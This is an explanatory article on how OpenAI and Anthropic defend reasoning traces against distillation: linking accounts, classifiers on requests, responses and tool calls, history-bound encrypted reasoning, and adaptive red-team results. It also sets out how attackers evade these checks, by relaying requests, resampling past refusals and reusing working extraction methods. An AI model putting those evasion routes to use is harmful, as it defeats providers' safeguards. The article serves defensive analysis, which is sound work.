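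Evidence about groups of accounts helps because small signs can add up. 日本時事新聞 says only that OpenAI looks for connections between the features of requests and accounts. Anthropic has given more detail about DeepSeek's case, in which it found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods, and coordinated timing across accounts. It interpreted these as "load balancing", or dividing the work among accounts to get more done and avoid detection.

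A standard way to combine such signs is Bayes' rule. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that an account belongs to a distiller, and $e_1$ to $e_n$ the signs that the account shows. If the signs are independent of each other, given whether the account is a distiller's, then

$$\frac{P(D \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n)}{P(\text{not } D \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid D)}{P(e_i \mid \text{not } D)}$$

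The left side is the odds that the account belongs to a distiller, given the evidence. The right side is the odds before seeing the evidence, multiplied by a ratio for each sign. Each ratio is how many times more common the sign is among distillers than among everyone else. OpenAI has not published its method or any such numbers, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a distiller.

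| Sign | Share of distillers' accounts | Share of other accounts | Ratio | Probability of a distiller so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for full solutions to hard problems | 80% | 8% | 10 | 0.1% |
| Shares a payment card with at least 20 other accounts | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 23% |
| Sends requests in step with those accounts | 40% | 1% | 40 | 92% |

Based on the content of the requests alone, the probability that an account belongs to a distiller is only one in a thousand. If OpenAI closed accounts on that evidence, it would close about 1,000 innocent accounts for every distiller's. The shared card and the timing raise the probability to 92%.

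Distillers can try to weaken the signs. Just Security describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and deliberately mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones. The relay that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot would be even harder to detect from content, because the requests came from real customers with real problems. If the content of the requests isn't evidence either way, the first ratio in the table becomes 1 and the final probability drops to 55%. The distiller could also use a separate card and internet address for every account and send requests at random times, but that costs money and slows the work.

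The calculation can also wrongly implicate innocent users, because the signs are often not independent. For example, a university might pay for its students' accounts with one card and set the whole class the same difficult exercise. The students would then share a card, ask for full solutions and all be active on the same afternoon. Among innocent accounts that share a card, acting in step might be quite common, say 20% instead of 1%. The third ratio is then 2 instead of 40, and the probability is 38%, far below the 92% an investigator would get by treating the signs as independent.

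### Closing accounts in groups

When OpenAI concludes that a group of accounts has broken its rules, it acts against the whole group. Closing only the accounts caught making a forbidden request would let the operator continue with the others. 新智元 describes this approach as a form of collective punishment, in which one exposed account gets every linked account shut down and the users lose their data.

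How fair that is depends on how OpenAI decides which accounts belong to a group. Suppose account A shares a card with account B, and B shares an office network with account C. If any shared feature links two accounts, A and C end up in the same group even though they have nothing in common. A stricter rule, such as requiring several links to accounts already known to be abusive, would leave C out of the group but also miss more of the distiller's accounts. OpenAI has not said where it sets the threshold. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's document has no figure for legitimate requests blocked by mistake, and the newspaper mentions no figure for accounts closed by mistake.

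The published figure is for account closures, which run to thousands or tens of thousands a week. The July campaign was not exceptional by that measure, since a busy week's closures could include all 15,000 of its users. OpenAI also says that closures rose sharply in the summer. The increase could mean that there were more distillers, that OpenAI became better at finding them, or that it began to act on weaker evidence.

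Distillers can replace closed accounts, so a large number of closures doesn't necessarily mean they get much less. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February, others replaced them within hours. Johnson cites security experts at Google and elsewhere who say Chinese companies buy accounts by the thousand on black and gray markets. Some of the accounts OpenAI closes each week may therefore be replacements used by the same few operations.

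How quickly OpenAI closes accounts probably matters more than how many it closes. If a group of accounts works for $T$ hours before OpenAI closes it, and the distiller needs $R$ hours to replace it, the operation runs for a fraction $T/(T+R)$ of the time. If replacement takes six hours, a distiller who loses every account after a week still operates 97% of the time, compared with 50% if OpenAI closes the accounts after six hours.

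Closing accounts early also makes each response more expensive. Suppose an account costs $5 (again an invented number). A distiller who gets 670 responses from each account pays less than a cent per response, so 800,000 responses cost about $6,000 in accounts. At four responses per account, the same collection costs $1 million. A large AI company could still afford that, but a small one might not. It would also be hard to buy 200,000 accounts without leaving traces.

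OpenAI could also leave a suspicious account open and change the responses it receives. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies recommend targeted changes to responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation. A banned distiller knows immediately to buy new accounts, whereas one who receives subtly less useful text may not notice for a while. The trace rewriting that Ma and colleagues tested works this way. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why, and would have no ban to appeal.

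### Sharing what one company learns

A distiller whose accounts OpenAI closes can try another provider. OpenAI therefore shares clues about distillers' methods with other AI companies, 日本時事新聞 reports. After the July campaign, it also gave information to groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI told the press that other developers' models had the same vulnerability, so the information was useful to them too.

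The agencies' advice also recommends such sharing, which may help most with attribution. A network of accounts that looks ambiguous to one company may look much clearer once a second company has seen the same infrastructure sending the same kind of requests. Anthropic used this sort of evidence in February.

Some clues stay useful longer than others. A list of account names is nearly worthless if the operators replace their accounts within hours, and internet addresses are not hard to change. A description of a technique is useful until the distillers invent another one. OpenAI hasn't published which clues it shares, or how quickly. The July campaign ended about four days after its peak, so a warning that took a week would have come too late for any provider under attack at the same time.

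### The rules since November 20, 2026

To close an account, OpenAI needs a rule that the account has broken. Its revised Usage Policies include two such rules, which ban building a substitute for its models and extracting protected reasoning.

OpenAI's ban on using its models to build substitutes covers more than fine-tuning on their answers. According to 日本時事新聞, it also forbids using them to write training tasks, grade or rank responses, or select data for a substitute. A rival that writes all of its own training examples but has an OpenAI model pick the best ones would break the rule. These uses overlap with the critiquing, grading and data-generation methods that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Hiding the reasoning does little against those methods, so the rules and account closures are arguably the main defense.

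Both bans also apply to people who act on someone else's behalf and to people who don't train any model themselves. Otherwise, a rival could hire a data company to collect the responses, and the data company could truthfully say it wasn't building a competing model.

The ban on extraction is much easier to enforce than the other ban because the attempt takes place in the request itself. OpenAI can close the account for the attempt without knowing who the customer is or whether a student model exists.

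The revised policies also require OpenAI's review and approval before anyone runs a service that connects third parties directly to its models, such as a website that sells access to a dozen companies' models and forwards each request unchanged. A company that only builds the models into a feature of its own app, such as a travel site with a booking assistant, doesn't need approval. It's not obvious how OpenAI would classify a programming tool that lets users choose a model and adds only a few instructions of its own.

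Intermediaries hide the signs that OpenAI uses to link accounts. If 500 customers go through one reseller, OpenAI may see one payment method and one set of internet addresses for all of them. A distiller among the 500 is hard to pick out, and closing the reseller's account would cut off the other 499. Requiring approval lets OpenAI ask beforehand how a reseller checks its customers, although the coverage doesn't say what the review involves. It also makes it simpler to act against unapproved services. A company that secretly relayed its customers' requests to an OpenAI model, as Anthropic says Moonshot did with Claude, would break the rule even if it kept nothing for training.

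The new rules mainly affect businesses that want to keep working with OpenAI, such as data suppliers and resellers. If those businesses become more careful about their customers, distillers will have to rely more on the gray market. The rules won't deter people who already use false names and fraudulent accounts.

### Models that partners host

OpenAI has less control over accounts on services it doesn't run. Partners also host its models for their own customers, and OpenAI admitted in September that these deployments had weaker protection than its own. A customer who buys access from a partner typically gives their name, payment method and network address to the partner, not to OpenAI. To find a campaign that uses both services, someone would have to combine the two companies' records, and banning an account on OpenAI's service may have no effect on an account with the partner.

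OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it has closed this gap. The most detailed account of the November document, from 日本時事新聞, mentions no fix for partner-hosted models, but it reports that OpenAI advises other developers to agree on common enforcement standards with their partners. OpenAI may have done this with its own partners by now. If it hasn't, a distiller who loses thousands of accounts on OpenAI's service could continue distilling the same models through a partner.

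## How do the defenses on a single request work?

OpenAI can close a group of accounts only after it has found them. Until then, it can protect against a distiller only through how it handles each request. It uses several defenses at this stage, so that if one fails, another may still stop the attack. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 18 post on its general approach, calls this "defense in depth".

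An attempt to extract reasoning has to get past the model's training, a classifier that checks the request, another that checks the response, and API rules on which encrypted reasoning a model may use. 日本時事新聞 describes these defenses in roughly that order, though a classifier can also check a request before the model starts processing it.

### Training the model to refuse

OpenAI's refusal training uses attacks that succeeded in the past. The training must also leave the model willing to give ordinary explanations of its answers. The model should show a student how to factor 91 and tell a programmer why it preferred one fix to another, but it should refuse requests for the exact text it wrote while working. All three requests ask how the model reached an answer, so a model trained only on attacks and refusals might learn to refuse any request that mentions its thinking.

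Past attacks are a good guide to future ones only if distillers keep using similar methods. According to Johnson, OpenAI called the technique in the July campaign "novel", so the training data of a model that finished training in June probably contained no examples of it.

Refusals are also somewhat random. A language model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time, someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. A distiller with thousands of accounts can easily repeat requests.

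Refusal training has an advantage over the other defenses because it is part of the model. When a partner hosts an OpenAI model for its own customers, the model keeps its refusals, but someone has to set up the classifiers and API rules again on the partner's service. This may be partly why OpenAI described its partners' deployments as less well protected than its own, although it has not said which defenses they lacked.

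### Checking the request

The input classifier checks user messages for extraction attempts. It can catch attempts that would get past the model, because it only has to sort each request into one of two groups. The model's task is to do what the user asks, which a cleverly worded request can exploit. The classifier is also much smaller than a frontier model, so OpenAI can presumably retrain it within days of discovering a new attack, while the model itself might have to wait for its next version.

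A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the company chooses the score above which it blocks. Suppose a million requests include 100 attempts at extraction (these numbers are invented). With a low threshold, the classifier might catch 95 of the attempts but also block 5,000 ordinary requests. With a high threshold, it might catch 70 attempts and block 100 ordinary requests. A company that doesn't want to annoy its customers will be tempted to choose the high threshold, especially if it has other defenses to catch the 30 attempts the classifier misses.

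A second classifier can make this choice easier. The first classifier uses the low threshold and passes every request it flags, 5,095 in this example, to a larger, more accurate one. The larger classifier reads only about 0.5% of the traffic, which makes it affordable to run. If it clears 4,900 of the ordinary requests and still flags 90 of the attempts, the pair does better by most measures than the first classifier alone at either threshold. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier against extraction, but does not say how the stages divide the work or whether OpenAI's classifiers also have stages.

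No threshold for the input classifier helps when the request contains no sign of an attack. A model sometimes includes part of its reasoning in an answer unprompted, for example because it fails to distinguish which text is for the user. The classifier also can't tell from a request's wording whether encrypted reasoning sent with it by the user comes from another conversation, as it did in the July campaign.

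### Checking the response

The output classifier looks for leaked reasoning in the model's response. It doesn't need to recognize the attack, because every successful attack, however new, puts protected reasoning in the response. This makes it the best of the three defenses so far against techniques OpenAI has never seen, as long as it can tell leaked reasoning from a legitimate explanation.

On short problems, a good explanation is often impossible to tell apart from the reasoning trace, and perhaps there is no need to. An explanation of how to factor 91 would contain the same steps as the trace, in nearly the same words. The two look quite different on a task that took the model an hour. The trace from such a task, which is the kind a distiller most wants, may run to many thousands of words, with false starts, repeated checks and notes that make sense only in context. An explanation would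 leave almost all of this out.

OpenAI has the trace when it checks the response, so it could compare the two texts. The published accounts don't specify whether it does this or whether the classifier uses only the response's style.

It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of these defenses together. If an attack gets past refusal training one time in five, past the input classifier one time in five, and past the output classifier one time in five, it would get past all of them with probability

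$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008$$

or once in 125 attempts. This is only right if the failures are independent. The general formula for three defenses is

$$P(\text{all fail}) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2)$$

where $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ are the failures of the three defenses, and the vertical bar means "given that". If an attack that gets past one defense has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, the result is $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, or once in 20 attempts.

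Refusal training and the input classifier probably tend to fail on the same attacks. Both are based on the request, and if OpenAI trains both on the same collection of past attacks, both will be weak against attacks missing from it. The output classifier uses different evidence, the model's response, so it should add more protection than a second input classifier of the same quality would.

### Why tool calls need checking too

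Many models can use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model writes the name of the tool and the values to use, and the developer's software runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. For example, if a user asks for the weather in Paris, the model might call a weather tool with the value "Paris".

The developer's software receives these values as well as the final answer, and the developer can store both. A classifier that checked only the answer would miss any reasoning that slipped into a tool's values, so OpenAI checks both. It checks the values before they reach the developer's software, according to O'Shei's blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

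The check is harder for some tools than for others. The input to a weather tool is normally a place name, so three paragraphs of deliberation would stand out. A tool that writes code or saves notes takes long passages of free text, where some commentary is normal. For example, programmers like a model to explain in a comment why it changed a line. The classifier has to distinguish such comments from protected reasoning, as it does with explanations in an answer.

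Tool calls also make up a large part of what some models write. A model that works alone on a programming task may read dozens of files, and run the tests and edit the code many times, before finishing with a short report. Nearly everything it sends to the developer's software before the report is a tool call.

### Checking text that users see as it appears

Most chat services stream their answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it. This is a problem for an output classifier because a company can't take back text that a user's software has already received. Neither 日本時事新聞 nor O’Shei explains how OpenAI deals with this.

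One general solution is to hold back the most recent part of the text. Suppose that the service always keeps the latest $B$ tokens to itself while the classifier reads them, and that the classifier needs to see $k$ tokens of leaked reasoning before it can recognize the leak. When it does, the service stops the response. The number of leaked tokens that have reached the user by then is

$$\max(0,\; k - B)$$

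With $B = 100$ and $k = 150$, the user gets 50 tokens of reasoning. If the service holds back 150 tokens or more, the user gets none. But at 50 tokens per second, holding back 150 tokens delays the start of the answer by three seconds. People in a live conversation would notice that delay, but it would hardly matter for a task that takes an hour.

Tool calls are easier in this respect. Software generally can't run a tool until it has all the values, so the service can check the complete call before releasing it. This adds only the time the check takes.

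Holding text back doesn't help against leaks that are too small to recognize. If each response leaks a sentence or two, they may all pass, and a distiller who collects enough of them still gets some useful material. OpenAI would then have to notice the pattern across many requests or accounts.

### Why encrypted reasoning could move

The remaining defenses concern reasoning from earlier in a conversation. They are easier to understand if you know how a program holds a conversation with a model.

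By default, each API request is independent of earlier ones. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a developer documentation page that predates GPT-6.2, describes several ways to connect requests. For example, a developer can let OpenAI store the conversation and refer to the previous response by its identifier. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days unless the developer turns this off. The 30-day limit doesn't apply to the contents of "conversation objects", a separate feature.

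Customers who use the identifiers don't need to handle encrypted reasoning. The difficulty is with customers who turn storage off and send the history back themselves, including the encrypted reasoning, because OpenAI has to accept whatever they send.

These customers could still send the encrypted reasoning back somewhere other than the conversation it came from. If a server can decrypt a block whenever it arrives, the block works equally well in the original conversation, an altered version of it, a new conversation, or a request to a different model. This was convenient for honest developers, but it also let a distiller choose the circumstances in which to try to get the model to write the reasoning out.

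OpenAI's first fix, which it announced on September 30, closed the route between conversations that the July campaign had used. Johnson does not describe how the fix works.

The GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI released on November 17, have a broader rule. OpenAI ties each piece of reasoning to the history of the conversation that produced it, and if someone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. O'Shei says the purpose is to stop callers from getting the model to unpack its earlier thoughts "under modified framing". This rule would also block transfers between conversations, since a new conversation has a different history. Checking only which conversation a piece of reasoning came from would not detect edits to that conversation.

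In *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, a news article for online marketers, Southern (2026) notes that OpenAI also points out the change for edited history in its guide to the new model. The change matters to more people than distillers because legitimate software routinely edits its history.

### How a server can tell that the history has changed

The published accounts describe OpenAI's rule but not how OpenAI implements it. A standard way to implement such a rule is with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. In practice, changing even one character of the text changes the fingerprint.

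Let $r_k$ be a piece of reasoning and $h_k$ everything in the conversation before it. The server computes the fingerprint $H(h_k)$ and encrypts it together with the reasoning, using a secret key $K$:

$$b_k = E_K\big(r_k,\; H(h_k)\big)$$

The developer's software receives the block $b_k$, stores it, and later sends it back along with a history $h'_k$, which may or may not be the original. The server decrypts the block and computes the fingerprint of the history it has just received. It lets the model use the reasoning only if

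$$H(h'_k) = H(h_k)$$

If the encryption also detects tampering, as modern methods do, a developer without the key can't replace the fingerprint in the block with a new one. The server also doesn't need to store anything about the conversation, which matters for customers who aren't allowed to let OpenAI keep their data.

Anthropic has a very similar rule for its newer Claude models and documents it in much more detail. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each block of reasoning carries a signature, which the API uses to check that the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools the model may use, and every earlier message are unchanged. If any of these has changed, that block and every later one become invalid. OpenAI's rule appears to cover much the same changes. According to 日本時事新聞, replacing old messages with a summary, shortening tool results, or changing the settings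 partway through causes GPT-6.2 to lose later reasoning.

OpenAI's API drops the reasoning automatically, while Anthropic lets developers choose between dropping it and getting an error message. The error interrupts the program but makes the cause obvious. If software loses the reasoning silently, its developer may notice only that the model has become slower and more expensive.

### An example with five messages

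Suppose a programmer is using an assistant whose software keeps the conversation history itself. In message 1, the programmer asks why a test fails. The model reasons about it (call this reasoning R2) and replies in message 2 with a long list of possible causes. In message 3, the programmer rules out the first cause. The model reasons again (R4) and concludes in message 4 that a function mishandles dates. In message 5, the programmer asks the model to fix the function.

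The software now sends all five messages to the model, together with R2 and R4 in encrypted form. The model can use both. They contain the causes it has considered, its reasons for settling on the date function, and perhaps some repairs it has already rejected, so it can start writing the fix almost immediately.

Now suppose that the software shortens message 2 before sending the history, because the list of causes was long and the programmer pays for every token. R4 came after message 2, so its history no longer matches and the API drops it. R2 came before message 2. The only message in its history is message 1, which is unchanged, so by the rule R2 survives. (If OpenAI treats a reply and the reasoning behind it as a single unit, R2 would go as well. Under the rule that Anthropic documents, it would stay.)

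| What the software sends | R2 | R4 |
|---|---|---|
| All five messages, unchanged | Kept | Kept |
| The same, but with message 2 shortened | Kept | Dropped |
| The same, but with message 1 reworded | Dropped | Dropped |
| Both pieces of reasoning in a new conversation | Dropped | Dropped |
| All five messages, unchanged, to an older and less protected model | Dropped | Dropped |

After the edit to message 2, the model can still read its conclusion in message 4, but not the reasoning behind it. It will probably have to study the function again before repairing it. The new reasoning (R6) belongs to the edited history, so it will survive in later requests if the software doesn't change the shortened message again. But software that changes something near the beginning of every request, such as today's date in the standing instructions, loses nearly all the reasoning each time.

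"Kept" in the table means that the API accepts the reasoning, but whether the model uses it can depend on another setting. In August, before GPT-6.2, a user complained in the developer-forum thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that GPT-5.4 accepted an instruction to use the reasoning from all turns of a conversation, while GPT-5.2 rejected it and allowed only the current turn or an automatic choice.

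Long conversations eventually need shortening, because a model can take in only so much text at once. OpenAI provides its own compaction feature, which shortens the conversation and preserves the reasoning that comes afterwards. Anthropic makes the same exception, and starts its check from the most recent point at which its own servers compacted the conversation. The exception probably doesn't weaken the rule much, because the company's software writes the shortened version, so the company knows what replaced the old messages and a distiller can't choose the new wording.

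The history rule can't stop an extraction attempt that leaves the history unaltered. A distiller could hold a normal conversation and then ask for the reasoning in the next message, and the API would accept every block because each would be in its proper place. The rule also doesn't protect reasoning that the model is producing in response to the current request. In both cases, refusal training and the classifiers have to prevent the extraction.

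### Keeping new reasoning away from old models

OpenAI also stops models in older, less protected series from reading the reasoning of newer models, as the last row of the table shows. Without this restriction, a distiller could collect encrypted reasoning from the newest model and give it to whichever model was easiest to fool into revealing it, however good the newest model was at refusing. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra with its original defenses revealed reasoning far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra.

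Anthropic has a similar restriction and specifies which models can use each other's reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1 can use reasoning from Claude Opus 5, but not the reverse, while Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can use each other's. Reasoning can generally pass to the most capable models, but not from them to less capable ones. Some legitimate software switches to a less capable model partway through a conversation, for instance to handle an easy step with a cheaper one. The cheaper model can't use the earlier reasoning for that step, but the encrypted blocks stay in the history, and the better model can use them again when the conversation returns to it.

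The details of OpenAI's restriction are less clear. 日本時事新聞 reports that older model series can't read reasoning from newer ones, but not whether newer models can read older reasoning, or whether the two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, can read each other's.

### What about GPT-6 Astra?

The restriction protects the reasoning of new models, but not the reasoning that older models produce themselves. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, is only one release behind in its series, so its reasoning would still be very useful to most rivals. If distillers find GPT-6.2 too well defended, Astra is an obvious alternative for as long as OpenAI offers it.

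OpenAI says it has begun applying some of its improved defenses to GPT-6 Astra, but 日本時事新聞 doesn't name them. The classifiers are the most likely candidates because OpenAI can put them in front of Astra without changing the model. To improve refusals, it would have to further train a model that customers already rely on.

It is harder to guess whether OpenAI enforces the history rule for Astra. It could do so on its servers, but that would disrupt software that developers wrote when editing the history was harmless. Anthropic was cautious about this, applying its check only to Fable 5.1 and later models and turning it on by default only for accounts created since August 31, 2026. If OpenAI has been equally cautious, Astra may have better classifiers protecting its reasoning but still lack the stricter protection against edited histories.

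## How well do the defenses hold up in tests?

OpenAI tested its protections by having other AI models attack them. 日本時事新聞 reports that six models carried out the attacks and adapted their methods to the target's replies. OpenAI gave them only the information an outside user would have. It then measured the attack success rate across all six models combined, meaning the share of attacks that obtained the protected reasoning they aimed for.

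| What the attack aimed for | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 270-fold |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 25-fold |

These are large improvements, partly because the starting point was poor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, nearly six weeks after the July campaign peaked, and attackers with no inside knowledge could still extract earlier reasoning more than half the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate for the extraction of reasoning. Both results could well be right, because a model that is good at refusing to help with a cyberattack can still reveal its reasoning. General robustness is therefore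 a poor guide to this weakness.

Using attackers that adapt makes the test much harder to pass than replaying a list of old attacks. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, 2026) point out that defenses in several areas of machine learning did well against fixed attackers and later failed against adaptive ones. They argue that a result is meaningful only for a specified attacker, and that the specification should cover how many requests the attacker can send, how many different tasks it has available, and what the API allows it to do. The coverage of OpenAI's test describes what the attackers could see, but not how many requests or tasks they had.

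Such details can reverse a test's conclusion. Libon and colleagues re-examined antidistillation sampling, Savani and colleagues' method for making a teacher model's text less useful for training a student. The altered text often contained repetitive passages. Deleting them before training required no extra requests to the teacher and no knowledge of the defense, yet it raised the student's accuracy well above the published result.

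### Did the model improve, or the safeguards?

OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. To separate their effects, OpenAI would also have to test the old model with the new safeguards and the new model with the old ones. It could probably run some of these tests now, since it has begun applying some of the new defenses to GPT-6 Astra.

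Which defenses produced the improvement matters most to partners who host GPT-6.2 Astra, since only the refusal training comes with the model. If most of the improvement came from classifiers and API rules, a partner's service could be much easier to attack than one would expect from the 0.2% figure.

The table shows that earlier reasoning used to be the easier target and is now the harder one. This may be because refusals and classifiers protect both kinds of reasoning, while the rule that ties reasoning to its conversation history protects only the earlier kind. If refusals and classifiers cut both rates by the same factor of 25, they would have lowered the rate for earlier reasoning from 54.0% to about 2.1%, and the API rules would account for the remaining drop to 0.2%. This is a rough guess because a classifier might recognize one kind of attack more easily than the other.

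### What an average can hide

If all six attackers made the same number of attempts, a rate of 0.9% could mean that each succeeded 0.9% of the time, or that one succeeded 5.4% of the time and the other five never did. A distiller needs only one good attacker, so the highest of the six rates would be more informative than the average.

Real distillers may also be better than all six automated attackers. The operators of the July campaign used a technique that was new to OpenAI, and it isn't clear that an automated attacker would have come up with it. OpenAI may also have used the same six attackers while developing the defenses. If so, the defenses might be fitted to those six and work less well against others.

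It is also unclear what counts as one attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak a Llama 2 model. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the more successful method had 392 tries at each harmful request and the other had one. A method that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the number of tries alone might explain the gap.

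OpenAI's attackers presumably sent several requests per attack, since they needed to see replies in order to adapt. If each attack consisted of 20 requests and 0.2% of attacks succeeded, the success rate per request was about 0.01%. If 0.2% is the rate per request, an attacker who sends 20 requests has about a 3.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI also needed some way to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate $m$ is then

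$$m = t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

At rates this low, small errors by the judge have large effects. If the judge recognizes every successful attack but also counts one failed attack in 1,000 as a success, a measured rate of 0.2% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.1%. If it never counts a failed attack as a success but misses half of the successful ones, the true rate is 0.4%. Missed successes are the bigger concern, because a judge that looked for leaks in the same way as the output classifier would tend to miss the same leaks, and the test would count them as successful defenses. OpenAI could avoid this by comparing each response directly with the reasoning trace, but the coverage doesn't explain how OpenAI judged success or how much text an attacker had to obtain.

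The measured success rate is also subject to sampling error. Two successes in 1,000 independent attacks would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.02% to 0.7%, while 20 successes in 10,000 would narrow the range to about 0.1% to 0.3%. Neither 日本時事新聞 nor webindia123 reports how many attacks OpenAI ran.

These issues probably don't account for the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%, provided that OpenAI tested both models in the same way. But they make the exact value of 0.2% less reliable than the direction and rough size of the change.

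### From a success rate to a training set

At a success rate of 0.2%, 1,000 attempts yield about 2 successes, down from 540 at the old rate. For reasoning from the current request, 1,000 attempts yield 9 successes, down from 229.

An attacker who keeps trying will still get something eventually. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

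$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.002$, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at 347 attempts. At $p = 0.009$, it does so at 77. This would be alarming if the attacker wanted instructions for making a pathogen, since one success might be enough. But a distiller who obtains one reasoning trace has just one training example, which is close to useless.

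A distiller needs many traces. The next table shows how many attempts it would take, on average, to collect 25,000 traces (the number of answers in Jahan and Sun's experiment) or 800,000 (roughly the number of samples DeepSeek used for its smaller models).

| Traces wanted | GPT-6 Astra, earlier reasoning (54.0%) | GPT-6.2 Astra, earlier reasoning (0.2%) | GPT-6.2 Astra, current reasoning (0.9%) |
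|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 46,000 | 12.5 million | 2.8 million |
| 800,000 | 1.5 million | 400 million | 89 million |

A distiller can choose which kind of reasoning to target, and would choose the easier one. That used to be earlier reasoning, at 54.0%, and is now current reasoning, at 0.9%. Against such a distiller, the defenses have improved 60-fold, which is a large improvement but smaller than the 270-fold one in the headline figure.

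Whether a factor of 60 is enough depends on how many attempts OpenAI lets through. The three campaigns Anthropic described in February made 16 million exchanges. If every exchange had been an attack with a 0.9% chance of success, they would have yielded 144,000 traces, which is plenty for a narrow project. But those campaigns used about 24,000 accounts. If each account lasted only four attempts, the average during the July campaign's two busiest days, 2.8 million attempts would take about 700,000 accounts. A low success rate therefore also helps investigators look for coordinated accounts, because distillers must make many more suspicious requests for each trace they get.

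### Attackers who find a method that works

The calculations above treat each attempt as independent, which is unrealistic because an attacker who finds a method that works has good reason to reuse it.

Consider an attacker who has a 0.2% chance of finding a working method on each attempt, and whose method then succeeds half the time. In 1,000 attempts this attacker can expect about 285 traces, not 2. That average includes the 14% chance of finding no method at all. (The 50% is invented, but a method that worked once by exploiting a real flaw could easily do this well.)

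The July campaign would fit this pattern if its operators spent the three quiet weeks before the surge experimenting.

The value of a reusable method depends on how soon OpenAI blocks it. If OpenAI always blocks a method after 100 further uses, the attacker in this example needs an average of 500 attempts to find each method and gets about 51 traces from it, or 85 traces per 1,000 attempts. That is much better for OpenAI than 285, but more than 40 times the yield that the 0.2% rate would imply.

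The attackers in OpenAI's test adapted to the target's replies, and they may also have carried successful methods over from one attack to the next. If they did, the 0.2% already includes the gains from reuse, which would make the result considerably more reassuring. If they started each attack from scratch, the 0.2% measures how hard it is to find a successful method, but not how much someone could do with it.

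Attempts can also be dependent in ways that help OpenAI. A method that fails once may fail every time, and repeated failures may get the attacker's account closed. Success may also be concentrated in a few easy tasks. If the model always reveals its reasoning on 0.2% of tasks and never on the rest, a distiller can get only those tasks' traces, whereas an independent 0.2% chance on every attempt would let it get any particular trace in 500 attempts on average.

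### Campaigns that OpenAI didn't notice

The extraction test covers single attacks, not the detection of coordinated campaigns. For its detection work, OpenAI reports how many accounts it acts against each week, which doesn't show how many it misses. If OpenAI closes 10,000 distillers' accounts in a week, the total may have been 11,000 or 100,000. The count is at best a lower limit on the number of distillers' accounts, and only to the extent that the closed accounts really belonged to distillers.

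The count also doesn't show how much the distillers got before OpenAI closed the accounts. In February, Anthropic said it had discovered MiniMax's campaign unusually early, before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax had still made more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

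OpenAI could estimate what its detection system misses by having a separate team run a mock distillation campaign, with realistic accounts and payment methods, and timing how long investigators take to find it. Two companies could also compare the networks of distillers they have found independently. If one found 40, the other found 30, and 12 were on both lists, then the first company found 12 of the second's 30, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all networks. There would be about 100 networks in total, with 42 on neither list. Biologists use the same method to count fish. It fails if the companies share clues, because that makes their lists overlap more, and OpenAI and Anthropic both share clues with other developers.

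### Anthropic's results from October

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more exact measure, which was the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes Anthropic's methods, many of which resemble OpenAI's, including the rule against edited histories and the restriction on older models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organization that made the original request can use the resulting reasoning, so a distiller can't pass it to an account in another organization. Anthropic's two-stage classifier blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and the company considers it close to the standard of its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic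 has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

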